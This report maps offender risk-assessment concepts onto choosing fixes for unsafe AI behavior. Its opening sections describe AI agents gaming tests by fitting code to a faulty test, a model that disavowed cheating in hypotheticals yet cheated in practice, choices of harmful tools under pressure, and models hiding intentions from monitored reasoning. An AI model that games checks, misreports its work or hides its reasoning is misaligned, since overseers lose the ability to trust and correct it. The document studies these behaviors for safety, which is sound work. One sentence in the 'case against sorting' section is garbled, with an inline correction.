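# Fixed and modifiable causes of unsafe behavior in AI models, and how to match interventions to them

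## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text of its own. Companies connect many of these models to software that lets them edit files, search the web or run code, and a model used this way is called an agent. Developers test models for unsafe behavior before and after release, and they often find some, such as misreporting work, cheating on tasks or entering systems without permission. The developer can then retrain the underlying model from an early point, which costs the most, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. It can also change the instructions that accompany each task, or leave the model alone and restrict what it can access and who can use it. The right choice depends on what causes the behavior and what would change it, and developers can't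 determine either from a test score alone.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the function had to recognize palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but the faulty test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted once every test passed. Five of the models cheated in 65% to 100% of their 120 attempts each, mostly by making their own program fit the faulty test. The other two, both Claude models from Anthropic, never cheated.

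Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction saying that the specification takes priority over a conflicting test and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the 280 attempts with this instruction involved cheating, whereas the five offending models had cheated in 88% of the matching attempts without it. Ozer and Nti added this condition after their main runs and class it as exploratory, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A notice that a human auditor would review every file change had much less effect, reducing cheating in two of the five models and barely changing it in the other three.

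A developer who responded to the first result by retraining the model would have put a lot of work into a problem that an instruction solves. But instructions are only part of the answer, because, as Ozer and Nti point out, nobody can write a clarifying sentence for every conflict in advance. The Claude models didn't need the instruction because they already had the right default.

### How a model is made, and who controls each stage

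Training starts from a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds the network text and adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Pretraining provides most of the model's knowledge and uses most of the computation. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in midtraining, and 330 billion in the supervised part of post-training (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

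Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller, selected body of text, typically with more code, longer documents and more instructions and answers. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now go through such a stage, but developers have published little about how they build it. This makes it harder to trace a model's tendencies to their source.

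Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged their parameters into one model and fine-tuned the result, all in 13.3 days.

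The training stages overlap in the kinds of data they use. The K2 Team put instruction-following data into pretraining and records of agents at work into midtraining, so its model had already been trained on many examples of assistant behavior before post-training began. Tracing an unsafe behavior to pretraining is therefore an incomplete diagnosis until someone checks what data the developer included in that stage.

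The last of these is context, which is everything the model receives at the time of use: instructions, tools, documents, and the situation the task describes. Context changes the output but not the parameters, and its effect lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying it.

Few of the people who deal with a model can reach all of these stages.

| Party | What it can change | What it has to accept |
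|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data and methods at every training stage, default instructions, access | The cost of repeating pretraining |
| Customer who fine-tunes | The parameters, through further training on its own examples | The model it starts from |
| Operator, who builds a product on the model | Standing instructions, tools, permissions, monitoring | The parameters |
| User | The request and the material that comes with it | The parameters and the operator's setup |

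Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, reached a similar division by asking who could have prevented 18 incidents in which AI agents departed from rules or constraints. They assign reward design, monitoring and the rules for stopping a run to the developer. They make the evaluation partner or deployer responsible for isolating the test environment and stating clearly what is in scope, and the operator responsible for instructions and permissions. They also include a party missing from the table, the outside platforms that agents reach, such as software registries, which can verify accounts. The model controls none of these conditions, so they treat every measure directed at the model as the developer's duty.

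Outside groups can modify more of the causes of unsafe behavior when a developer releases a model openly. The K2 Team, for example, published saved copies of the parameters from every training stage, so an outside group with enough computing power can restart training from a point before post-training, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

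A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a driving test measures capability because it shows that a person can keep to the speed limit. The speed log of that person's delivery van over the next month is evidence of propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction.

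Capabilities and propensities also affect success differently. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) start from the standard formula of educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For propensities, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that its peak equals 1. Success is then likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In their example, a system with too little risk aversion is reckless and one with too much is paralyzed, so both choose badly. An intervention on a tendency can therefore overshoot, and developers have to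 keep this in mind when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

In their experiments, the two measures together predicted performance better than either alone, and a propensity estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on other tasks. The traits were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, and the researchers used instructions to push the models toward either extreme. These results support the measurement method more than any claim about dangerous behavior.

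*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose dangerous actions when a safe option is offered. It gives each model a safe tool and a harmful tool, says that both will complete the task, and warns against the harmful one. The simulated tools supply the skill needed, so a model's own skill cannot explain its choice. The benchmark then applies pressure, such as a shortage of time or resources. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name, while leaving its described function and the warnings unchanged, raised the rate of harmful choices by OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%. However, the safe tool always returned an error, so these scores describe how models behave when the safe option fails, a harsher condition than most ordinary use.

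Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for such tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of its coding attempts. Its later behavior under the clarifying instruction showed that it could handle the same conflict honestly, so the failure was one of propensity.

### The proposal and where it comes from

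Courts, prisons and probation services face a comparable decision about people, and they use offender risk assessment to inform it. Public Safety Canada's *Approaches to offender risk assessment* (1999) says an assessment should establish how likely the person is to commit a new offense and what can reduce that likelihood. Static risk factors are facts about the past that treatment cannot change, such as age at first offense and prior record. They predict long-term reoffending reasonably well but do not reflect later changes in the person, so a high static score may support a prison sentence while offering little guidance on when release would be safe. Dynamic risk factors can change, and the useful ones, such as substance abuse, unemployment and antisocial attitudes, respond to deliberate intervention. The Canadian review found that dynamic factors predict reoffending about as accurately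 as static ones, and it recommends aiming treatment at the dynamic factors most strongly related to criminal behavior.

A fuller scheme, the risk-need-responsivity model, turns this division into rules for whom to treat, what to treat and how. Public Safety Canada's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007) dates the model's first formal statement to 1990. The model still uses static factors. The National Institute of Corrections, a United States agency, includes them alongside dynamic factors when it explains how to match the level of service to the risk.

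The proposal for language models borrows this logic. A driver is anything that raises or lowers the rate of unsafe behavior. It is a fixed property for a given actor if that actor cannot change it with its means and budget. A modifiable disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way that fine-tuning or context can change. An assessor would sort the drivers into these two groups to decide which evaluation should guide which mitigation. The assessor would set access limits, isolation and monitoring based on the fixed properties and the worst the model could do, as shown by capability evaluations. The assessor would use propensity evaluations to identify the dispositions worth changing, then run new propensity tests to check whether the changes held.

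In the coding tasks, the operator controls the context, so it adds the missing instruction immediately. The developer investigates why two models didn't need the instruction and whether post-training could give other models the same default. For unforeseen conflicts, the operator checks the work against tests the agent cannot see, a safeguard Ozer and Nti also suggest.

This report sorts tendencies by what changes them rather than by where they came from. A one-sentence instruction might change a habit learned in pretraining, while a habit from a short fine-tuning run might be hard to change. Knowing a tendency's origin helps only to the extent that it predicts how the tendency will respond to an intervention.

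### The case against sorting

Pretraining and fine-tuning adjust the same parameters rather than separate parts of the network, and every output depends on all of those parameters and on the context. If the causes of unsafe behavior are entangled in this way, a list of fixed and modifiable causes may reflect little more than how the assessor chose to classify them. Work from outside the debate gives this worry some support. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a rate of misbehavior as a property of a model under a condition. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui (2026) found that the effect of an ethical instruction depends on the model.

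The practical danger is that a developer might label a tendency modifiable, fine-tune the model until it passes the test, and then relax the access limits, when the training had only moved the behavior to situations outside the test or made it harder to see. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an example from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which training that penalized bad intentions in a model's visible reasoning produced models that hid their intentions and kept misbehaving.

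This seems to us-free judgment a limit on the proposal more than a refutation of it.

[Correction: the line just above is garbled and should read: "This is a limit on the proposal more than a refutation of it."]

A developer doesn't need to know how the parameters divide up to measure whether an instruction or a fine-tuning run lowers the rate of misbehavior, as in the coding tasks. But the label "modifiable" then applies only to the conditions tested, and sorting causes into fixed and modifiable is useful only if the results carry over to new conditions.

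### Earlier borrowings from criminology

Criminologists have begun to study AI agents as actors. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, called for a field devoted to this and asked whether theories of human crime would suffice for it. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 11 families of criminological theory with their incidents and found that theories about opportunity, organizational failure and blocked goals fit best. Theories based on emotion or social attachment transferred badly. Ozer and Nti tested five theories experimentally. *PRISON* (2025) is a framework for evaluating how models behave in criminal contexts.

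Researchers have also tested punishment. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the study's 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its written profile included an instruction to create conflict, and the sanctions did not change that profile.

Work that draws on the assessment and treatment of offenders is rarer. *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (2026), a forensic psychiatrist's response to a psychodynamic assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that the HCR-20, a standard risk assessment instrument, separates historical, clinical and future-oriented factors. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) comes closest to discussing treatment. Fukui has treated perpetrators of sexual violence for more than twenty years and describes patients who learn to express remorse and write relapse-prevention plans while their conduct stays the same.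 To look for a parallel, Fukui ran 1,584 simulations of interacting agents in 16 languages. In the first study, giving more of the agents safety instructions reduced a composite index of harmful group behavior in English and raised it in Japanese. The increase in Japanese proved specific to one model, so it does not establish a general law, but it is a reason not to assume that an intervention transfers.

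These works borrow theories of why and where people offend, or a clinician's warning about treatment that changes only what patients say. None of them applies the whole rehabilitation scheme to AI, from sorting the risk factors to choosing treatment targets and matching the intensity and style of treatment to the case.

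## How rehabilitation research sorts risk factors and assigns treatment

The rehabilitation scheme grew out of an argument over whether treating offenders does any good. In the 1950s and 1960s, reviewers found that treatment lowered reoffending in about 50% to 60% of evaluations, which many people in the field thought promising. In the 1970s, Robert Martinson and colleagues reviewed more than 230 evaluations and found a similar proportion, but concluded that "nothing works". According to Public Safety Canada's 2007 report on the risk-need-responsivity model, criminal justice then turned toward harsher punishment, particularly in the United States. This history comes from insiders, since James Bonta and Donald Andrews, who wrote the report, also helped create the model.

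About half of all programs seem to succeed. In 1990, Andrews, Bonta and Hoge offered the principles of risk, need and responsivity as an explanation of how these programs differ from the rest.

Applying the principles requires a good assessment of each person. For much of the early twentieth century, probation officers, prison staff and clinicians judged risk from their own training and experience. *The Recent Past and Near Future of Risk and/or Need Assessment* (Andrews, Bonta and Wormith, 2006) reports that such judgments correlate with later offending at only about 0.12 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. From the 1970s, agencies adopted scales that add up points for items known to predict reoffending, and two of the classic scales reach about 0.3. Most of their items concern the past. A man who once abused drugs keeps that point however long he stays abstinent,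 so his score can rise but can hardly fall. Later instruments added questions about a person's current job, friends and family. One of these, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), reaches 0.36, so the new items gave staff problems they could work on without reducing accuracy.

### The three principles

Under the risk principle, the assessor estimates how likely a person is to reoffend and sets the amount of treatment to match. High-risk people get intensive treatment, partly because they have more problems to work on, and low-risk people get little. Doing the reverse wastes money and can do harm, but agencies are often tempted to do it because low-risk people cooperate more readily. Public Safety Canada cites a program in which low-risk people who received intensive services reoffended at about twice the rate of those who received minimal services.

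The need principle governs the choice of targets. The assessor looks through the person's dynamic factors for criminogenic needs, the ones with a direct link to criminal behavior. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith list eight major predictors of crime. One is a history of antisocial behavior, and the other seven are needs that treatment can address:

- an antisocial personality pattern, which includes impulsiveness and irritability
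- attitudes that favor crime
- criminal friends
- substance abuse
- family problems
- poor performance or satisfaction at school or work
- a lack of lawful leisure activities

Each need has its own intermediate goal. Staff address attitudes by challenging the person's excuses for crime, and friendships by helping the person spend more time with people who obey the law.

Many other problems deserve help but are poor targets if the aim is to reduce crime. Low self-esteem is the standard example. Bonta and Andrews warn that raising it without changing a person's attitudes to crime may simply produce "confident criminals". In a 131-study review published by Canada's public safety department (then PSEPC), anxiety and self-esteem were also among the weaker predictors of reoffending. Critics object that this approach neglects needs that matter to the person's happiness. Bonta and Andrews reply that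 the model leaves room for treating distress, but for a purpose other than reducing crime.

Under the responsivity principle, the assessor chooses a method of treatment based on how the person learns and what might get in the way. The general part of the principle is that staff should demonstrate the desired behavior, let the person practice it, and reward progress, because everyone learns new behavior best this way. The specific part is to adjust treatment to the individual. A person with limited verbal skills needs more practice and less talk, and a mother may need child care before she can attend. The plan can also account for severe anxiety as an obstacle to treatment, even though it is not a target.

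Andrews, Bonta and Wormith also list professional discretion, which lets staff depart from the three principles if they state their reasons.

### Static, stable and acute factors

Dynamic factors change at different speeds. In 2000, Hanson and Harris divided them into stable factors, such as impulsiveness or hostility, which last for months or years and change gradually, and acute factors, such as drug use, which can change within days or hours. The difference affects how often staff need to check each factor. An officer who reassesses someone twice a year may notice that the person has become less impulsive but will probably miss a week of heavy drug use.

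Douglas and Skeem (2005), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, considered the distinction useful but hypothetical, since researchers had hardly measured how fast these factors change. Davies, Lloyd and Polaschek (2023), in *Do Some Dynamic Risk Factors Signal Imminent Recidivism?*, tested it on high-risk men on parole in New Zealand, using a scale with separate stable and acute scores. Short-term changes in the acute score were more closely associated with imminent reoffending than those in the stable score. Changes in the acute score also added information beyond the man's latest acute score. This is good support for the distinction, although it comes from a single scale in one country, and Lloyd helped write the scale's scoring manual.

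Douglas and Skeem, writing mainly about psychiatric patients and mentally disordered offenders, also distinguish risk status from risk state. Risk status is how dangerous a person is compared with other people, which depends largely on static factors. Risk state is how likely that person is to become violent at a given time, which depends mostly on the current level of the dynamic factors. A man with a long record of assaults always has a high risk status, but his risk state may rise sharply in the week he starts drinking and gets a weapon.

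Clinicians can use risk status to decide who needs close attention and roughly how much, but they need risk state to decide when to step in and what to work on. Douglas and Skeem cite research in which the most seriously violent 5% of psychiatric patients accounted for 45% of all violent incidents. Clinicians who treat that group already know their patients are high-risk, so they mainly need to learn about their patients' risk state.

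### Why a changeable factor can be the wrong target

The word "dynamic" is too loose for choosing treatments, because it can describe anything that changes and helps predict reoffending. The biostatistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed stricter terms for medical research, which Douglas and Skeem apply to violence. Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, reserves "risk factor" for something that comes before the outcome and correlates with it, because a factor measured at the same time as the outcome could be a result of it. The other terms classify risk factors by whether they can change and what happens when they do.

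| Term | What researchers have shown | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker | It predicts the outcome and cannot change, like year of birth | Finding high-risk groups |
| Variable risk factor | It predicts the outcome and can change | Further study as a possible target |
| Variable marker | It is a variable risk factor, but nobody has shown that changing it changes the outcome | Prediction and monitoring |
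| Causal risk factor | It is a variable risk factor, and changing it changes the outcome | Treatment |

Every variable risk factor is therefore classed as either a variable marker or a causal risk factor, depending on the evidence so far. Kraemer, Kazdin, Offord and colleagues (1997) insist that this classification follow documented findings rather than beliefs or plausible theories. Even a factor that everyone expects to be causal is classed as a marker until an experiment shows that it is causal.

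These categories do not exactly match static and dynamic. A criminal record is static because treatment cannot shorten it, but it can grow, so it isn't fixed in Kraemer's sense. Age changes constantly, but no one can treat it. Public Safety Canada noted in 1999 that some assessors count age as dynamic because it changes.

Douglas and Skeem use drinking to show how a variable marker can be mistaken for a cause. Alcohol might cause violence by weakening a patient's self-control, so that drinking less would make him less violent. But he might instead drink because his friends do, and get into fights because of them. In an invented example, an agency supervises 200 men, 100 of whom belong to violent peer groups. Of those 100, 80 drink heavily, compared with 20 of the other 100. Half of the men in violent groups and a tenth of the others commit a violent offense within a year, whether or not they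 drink heavily.

Of the 100 heavy drinkers, 42 will offend (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1). Of the 100 other men, 18 will (20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1). Drinking therefore predicts violence well. Changes in drinking may predict it too, since men who leave a violent group will often drink less and fight less afterward. Yet if a program got all 100 drinkers sober without affecting their friendships, 42 of them would still offend.

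The agency could discover this by comparing men in the same kind of peer group and finding that drinkers and nondrinkers offend equally often. Douglas and Skeem describe a general procedure for such comparisons, which Kraemer and colleagues published in 2001. When two factors might both be causes, researchers check which comes first, whether they correlate, and whether one factor alone or both together best predict the outcome. The procedure can expose a poor candidate, but it cannot prove that the better one is a cause, because the peer group might itself be a proxy for something nobody measured. Proving that would require changing the men's peer groups and seeing whether their offending changes.

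Criminologists have often called a risk factor dynamic without evidence that it causes reoffending. Davies and colleagues give the usual definition, which goes back to Andrews and Bonta: a dynamic risk factor is associated with reoffending, it can change, and its changes are associated with reoffending. Drinking meets all three conditions in the invented example. But a researcher who only observes changes, without causing them, cannot tell a variable marker from a causal risk factor.

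The length of a study can also mislead researchers. In a hypothetical example from Kraemer, 30% of people with a certain factor develop a disorder, mostly early, while 50% of people without the factor develop it, mostly later. Researchers who stopped early would call the factor a risk factor, while those who continued long enough would call it protective. Labels such as "risk factor" therefore need a stated time period.

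### Two readings of one tendency

A more basic objection is that static and dynamic factors may not be different kinds of cause. For example, a man might have five convictions for impulsive offenses and also score high on a current test of impulsiveness. The convictions count as static and the test score as dynamic, but both may reflect the same poor self-control, measured at different times.

In *The current status of static and dynamic factors in sexual offender risk assessment*, Beech and Craig (2012) suggest that static factors are markers of sexual offenders' underlying psychological dispositions, while dynamic factors are the dispositions themselves. Public Safety Canada's *Giving Meaning to Risk Factors* (2010), which summarizes a literature review by Mann, Hanson and Thornton, goes a little further and treats both kinds as signs of lasting tendencies. For male sexual offenders, the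 tendencies most strongly related to reoffending are deviant sexual interests, difficulty forming intimate relationships with adults, and poor self-regulation. On this view, older people reoffend less because self-control and attitudes toward authority tend to change with age, not because of age itself.

The same idea appears in places in general offender assessment. The *Idaho LSI-R Scoring Guide* (2015), which Idaho correctional staff use with the inventory, describes criminal history as an indicator of low self-control. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith even set a treatment goal for a history of antisocial behavior, which is to build noncriminal ways of acting in risky situations.

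The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from sexual offenders, and Mann and colleagues relied partly on offenders' own explanations of their offenses. Some static factors probably measure other things as well. The Idaho guide, for instance, counts police contact before age 16 even if it was for truancy or breaking a curfew. Early contact may reflect a boy's self-control, but it may also depend on how many police worked in his neighborhood.

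If Beech and Craig are right, "static" and "dynamic" describe measurements, not causes. The distinction still helps assessors decide which measurement to rely on. According to Public Safety Canada, static factors predict well when the underlying tendency is very stable, but assessors should prefer a recent dynamic measurement when the tendency is likely to change. Staff also need dynamic factors to find out whether treatment has worked, because only a measurement that can go down can show improvement. On this view, assessors can't infer from an unchangeable record that the person can't change. Treatment can't erase the man's five convictions, but it may still improve the poor self-control that led to them.

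### A worked case

The LSI-R puts these ideas into practice. The Idaho Department of Correction's version, *Level of Service Inventory* (2019), is a scoresheet with 54 items in ten sections, and each item that applies adds one point to the risk score. Some items cover the person's whole life, while others cover only the past year or the day of the assessment. For some items, the officer first rates the person's situation from 0 to 3, and a rating of 0 or 1 adds a point.

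A hypothetical 29-year-old man is on probation for burglary. He has two earlier convictions, was first arrested at 15, has served time in jail, and violated an earlier probation. His school once suspended him. He later held a job for two years, but his last employer fired him seven months ago because drug use had made him unreliable, and he now depends on food stamps and falls behind on bills. He uses drugs several times a week and committed the burglary to pay for them. He had a drinking problem in his early twenties but no longer drinks. His brother and most of his friends have criminal records. He lives comfortably with his mother, gets along with his other relatives, and is content to be single. He has no organized activities and spends most of his free time watching television. Worry keeps him awake at night, and he saw a psychologist some years ago. He regrets the burglary, mostly because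 he got caught, and considers his sentence unfair.

| Section | Points | Points that treatment cannot remove | Role in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 5 of 10 | 5 | Intensity only |
| Education and employment | 7 of 10 | 2 | Target: steady work |
| Financial | 2 of 2 | 0 | No separate target |
| Family and marital | 1 of 4 | 1 | Intensity only |
| Accommodation | 0 of 3 | 0 | None |
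| Leisure and recreation | 2 of 2 | 0 | Target: organized activities |
| Companions | 3 of 5 | 0 | Target: law-abiding friends |
| Alcohol and drugs | 5 of 9 | 2 | Target: current drug use |
| Emotional and personal | 2 of 5 | 1 | Possible obstacle to treatment |
| Attitudes | 2 of 4 | 0 | Target: excuses for crime |
| Total | 29 of 54 | 11 | Sets the intensity |

All 29 points help set the intensity of treatment, including the 11 that no treatment can remove. Agencies choose their own cutoffs. In Colorado, the probation service has classed scores of 29 and above as high, while the prison department has used a cutoff of 27. The man would qualify for intensive treatment under either rule.

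The officer then looks for treatment targets among the 18 points that can change. On Idaho's bands, the man's scores for employment, companions, and alcohol and drugs are all moderate to high, and his score for attitudes is moderate. The IDOC scoresheet has a space for the most important criminogenic need and another for how ready the person is to change it. Percentages alone would be a poor guide to this choice, because the man scores 100% on finances and leisure, which have only two items each. The Idaho guide ranks criminal associates and antisocial thinking among the four most important needs, which is a reason to start with his friends and his excuses for the burglary, while treating his drug use at the same time.

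Under the *Idaho LSI-R Scoring Guide*, an officer who records a man as unemployed must also give him the lowest rating for his performance at work and his relations with coworkers and with supervisors, so unemployment adds four points. A satisfying full-time job could remove all four. A year without drugs would remove three more, for current drug use and the legal and work problems it caused. His total would then be 22, which Colorado's probation service would class as medium. The lifetime items for alcohol and drug problems would still add to his score.

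The officer leaves several problems alone. He cannot change the old convictions or the brother's record. The Idaho guide links the financial section to no criminogenic need, and a job would probably ease the man's money troubles anyway. The man's worrying is a less obvious case because it adds a point to his total and so helps to justify intensive treatment, but the need principle gives no reason to treat it to prevent burglary. The officer might still refer him for help, for his own sake or because he is too tired to attend a program. The guide links the emotional section to antisocial personality, one of the major needs, but this man's two points come from sleepless nights and a past visit to a psychologist. Neither suggests impulsiveness or hostility, so an officer who read only the section totals could easily choose the wrong target.

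The score also doesn't show what caused this particular man to offend. Research on groups suggests that friends, drugs and attitudes are good places to start, but his drug use might be a by-product of his friendships, like the drinking in the earlier example. For one item, the officer judges whether drug use contributed to his offenses, based on official records, the man's own account and knowledge of his situation, but without an experiment to test it. Working on both the drug use and the friendships gives the officer some protection if that judgment is wrong.

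## Whether changing a risk factor reduces reoffending

The officer in the last example expects that a man who finds steady work and stops using drugs will commit fewer burglaries. Three separate claims could support this expectation, and researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

| Claim | Study that can test it | What the study leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The factor predicts reoffending: men without jobs reoffend more | Measure the factor once, then follow people up | Whether a change in the factor matters |
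| Change in the factor predicts less reoffending: men who find work reoffend less than men who stay unemployed | Measure the factor at least twice, then follow people up | Whether something else produced both the change and the lower reoffending |
| Treatment that changes the factor causes less reoffending | Assign treatment at random, measure the factor in both groups, then follow people up | Whether the treatment worked through that factor or in some other way |

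*Agency, Criminogenic Risk and Needs, and Recidivism*, a study of 14,000 adults, supports only the first claim. People with very high scores for risk and needs were 13 times more likely to reoffend than people with very low scores. But the researchers did not track how anyone's needs changed, so an officer cannot infer from the result what would happen if a person's needs fell.

Measuring people twice fills that gap, but researchers can still mistake a by-product for a cause, as in the earlier example of drinking and violent friends. Random assignment deals with this problem because it makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. When a prison service can't assign people at random, researchers compare treated people with untreated people who have similar records, but incomplete or inaccurate records can make the comparison misleading.

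A successful trial shows that a program works, but not why. A job program might prevent burglaries because the men earn money, or because they spend the day away from their old friends. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the program with and without the part aimed at one factor.

### The evidence for the three principles

Most of the evidence on the risk-need-responsivity model concerns whole programs. Fazel, Hurton and colleagues (2024) assessed the quality of that evidence in *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*. They searched 20 years of research for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and found 26 on the model's three principles. These draw on at least 450 original studies.

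They report most results as odds ratios, with values above 1 favoring the model. If 40% of an untreated group reoffends, an odds ratio of 1.6 means that about 29% of the treated group does. In the abstract, the odds ratio for the risk principle is 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.3. In the results section, those figures are for programs aimed at criminogenic needs, and the odds ratio for the risk principle is 1.7. The pooled odds ratio for the general responsivity principle is 1.4. These effects are all moderate and would be worth having if they are real.

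The figure for the risk principle is hard to interpret for another reason. Fazel and colleagues say it compares high-risk people who took part in treatment with low-risk people who typically received little or none. The principle, however, is that intensive treatment helps high-risk people more than it helps low-risk people.

For the need principle, they also looked at how well assessment tools predict reoffending. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The abstract gives 0.62 to 0.64 for tools that reflect the need principle. The full results range from 0.62 to 0.70, and the pooled AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.64 when reviews by people who had developed the tools are excluded. A tool with an AUC of 0.64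 ranks the wrong person higher in more than a third of such pairs.

Fazel and colleagues find several faults in the evidence. Much of it comes from Andrews, Bonta, and their colleagues and students, and reviews by this group tend to report larger effects. For programs aimed at needs, for example, a review with ties to the developers reports an odds ratio of 2.7, while an independent one reports 1.6. Some of the developers have also held rights in the tools they study, such as the LSI-R, without disclosing this in their articles. Many reviews leave out basic facts such as sample sizes or even the list of studies they included. The original studies are also weak, because few assigned people at random and many did not say what treatment the comparison group received.

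The fourth fault is that reviewers usually test a principle by comparing the results of existing studies of programs that followed it with those of programs that did not. The two sets of programs may also differ in country, setting, type of offender and length of treatment, and any of these could explain the difference in results. The last fault is to assume that a factor that predicts reoffending well must cause it. Kraemer's distinction between markers and causal risk factors is meant to prevent this mistake. Fazel and colleagues conclude that authorities not yet using the model should not adopt it without better research.

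### Which objections to the review hold up

McGuire, Seto and colleagues reject that conclusion in *Significantly off target*, a 2025 reply. None of them helped develop the model, but one, Friedrich Lösel, co-wrote a review that Fazel's team criticizes.

They first object that the results are much more favorable than the conclusion suggests. All 32 odds ratios in the review's charts favor the model, and 24 have confidence intervals that exclude the possibility of no effect. The objection is fair, because Fazel's team calls the support "inconsistent" when the direction of the results is quite consistent. But this consistency doesn't settle how far to trust the results, because many of the reviews include the same original studies, and a bias in those studies would push all the ratios the same way.

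McGuire and colleagues are only partly right in their further complaint that Fazel's team assumed the developers were biased and removed their reviews without checking. The team compared the developers' reviews with the others and found larger effects in the developers' work, although the comparison involved very few reviews. Larger effects could also mean that developers deliver treatment more carefully, an explanation both papers mention. McGuire and colleagues are right that Fazel's team should have examined its own earlier reviews, which it included, for the same kind of bias.

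Their objection about the need principle is correct. The principle says that treatment works better when it addresses criminogenic needs, and the accuracy of a total score is almost no evidence either way. One of the tools in the analysis, the Static-99R, consists entirely of facts that treatment cannot change. But removing this evidence does not help the model much, because it leaves only three reviews of programs aimed at needs, and Fazel's team rated all three reviews as low in quality.

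The reply has good evidence for the general responsivity principle. It cites a review of 58 studies of cognitive-behavioral programs, which teach people to notice and change the thinking that leads them to offend. These programs had an odds ratio of 1.53, equivalent to a 25% drop in reoffending, and the 19 randomized studies gave results similar to the others. This supports the claim that such programs work on average, but it doesn't show that they work by changing any particular need.

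The evidence on specific responsivity is weaker than the reply suggests. McGuire and colleagues call it robust because none of the nine results was null. But five of the nine concern which groups, such as ethnic minorities or people with little motivation, drop out of treatment. These results may help staff decide whose treatment to adapt, but they do not show that adapting it works.

McGuire and colleagues also argue that the principles work best together, so testing them one at a time understates their value. They cite several reviews in which programs that followed more of the principles had larger effects. The argument is plausible, but this evidence relies on the same sorting of existing studies that Fazel's team criticized. One of the cited reviews is the one Lösel co-wrote on young offenders in Europe. Fazel's team had already pointed out that its differences between levels of adherence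 were not statistically significant, and McGuire and colleagues don't address this in their reply.

The reply also lists about ten relevant reviews that the search missed, so the umbrella review is less complete than it appears. However, a review can show that treatment works without testing the three principles. The reply points out that Fazel's team added up the items on AMSTAR-2, one of the quality checklists, into a single score, which the checklist's designers did not intend. The team's overall quality rating also counts missing information as zero, so a low rating may reflect poor reporting more than poor research.

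Finally, McGuire and colleagues ask what should replace the model. They borrow a comparison from the psychologist Devon Polaschek, who imagines researchers telling a cancer conference to stop a treatment until they know more. This argument gives a prison service good reason to keep a program that seems to help, but it is weaker against the advice Fazel's team actually gave, which was about places that have not yet adopted the model.

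The two sides agree more than the tone of the reply suggests. McGuire and colleagues accept that too few studies use random assignment, that comparison groups are often doubtful, and that many people drop out. They add that legal and practical limits often rule out random assignment for serious offenders. Programs that follow the model probably reduce reoffending somewhat, but there is little evidence that they do so by changing the needs they target.

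### Men who improved during treatment

*Understanding the Latent Structure of Dynamic Risk* (Olver, Thornton and Beggs Christofferson, 2021) provides evidence on individual needs from four combined groups of men, 1,431 in all, who had received treatment while in prison for sexual offenses in Canada or New Zealand. Raters had scored the men before and after treatment on the sexual offense version of the Violence Risk Scale. The scale has 17 dynamic items, such as impulsivity and substance abuse, each scored from 0 to 3. An item scored 2 or 3 becomes a treatment target, and the rater then judges how far the man has moved through five stages, from not seeing a problem to maintaining new behavior. Each step forward takes half a point off the score, except the first, which involves no change in behavior.

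Of the 1,289 men with complete records, 16.9% faced a new charge or conviction for a sexual offense over an average of 12.3 years. Improvement on each of the 17 items was associated with less sexual reoffending. For substance abuse, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups reoffend over time, was 0.27. Men who improved by one additional point therefore reoffended at roughly a quarter of the rate.

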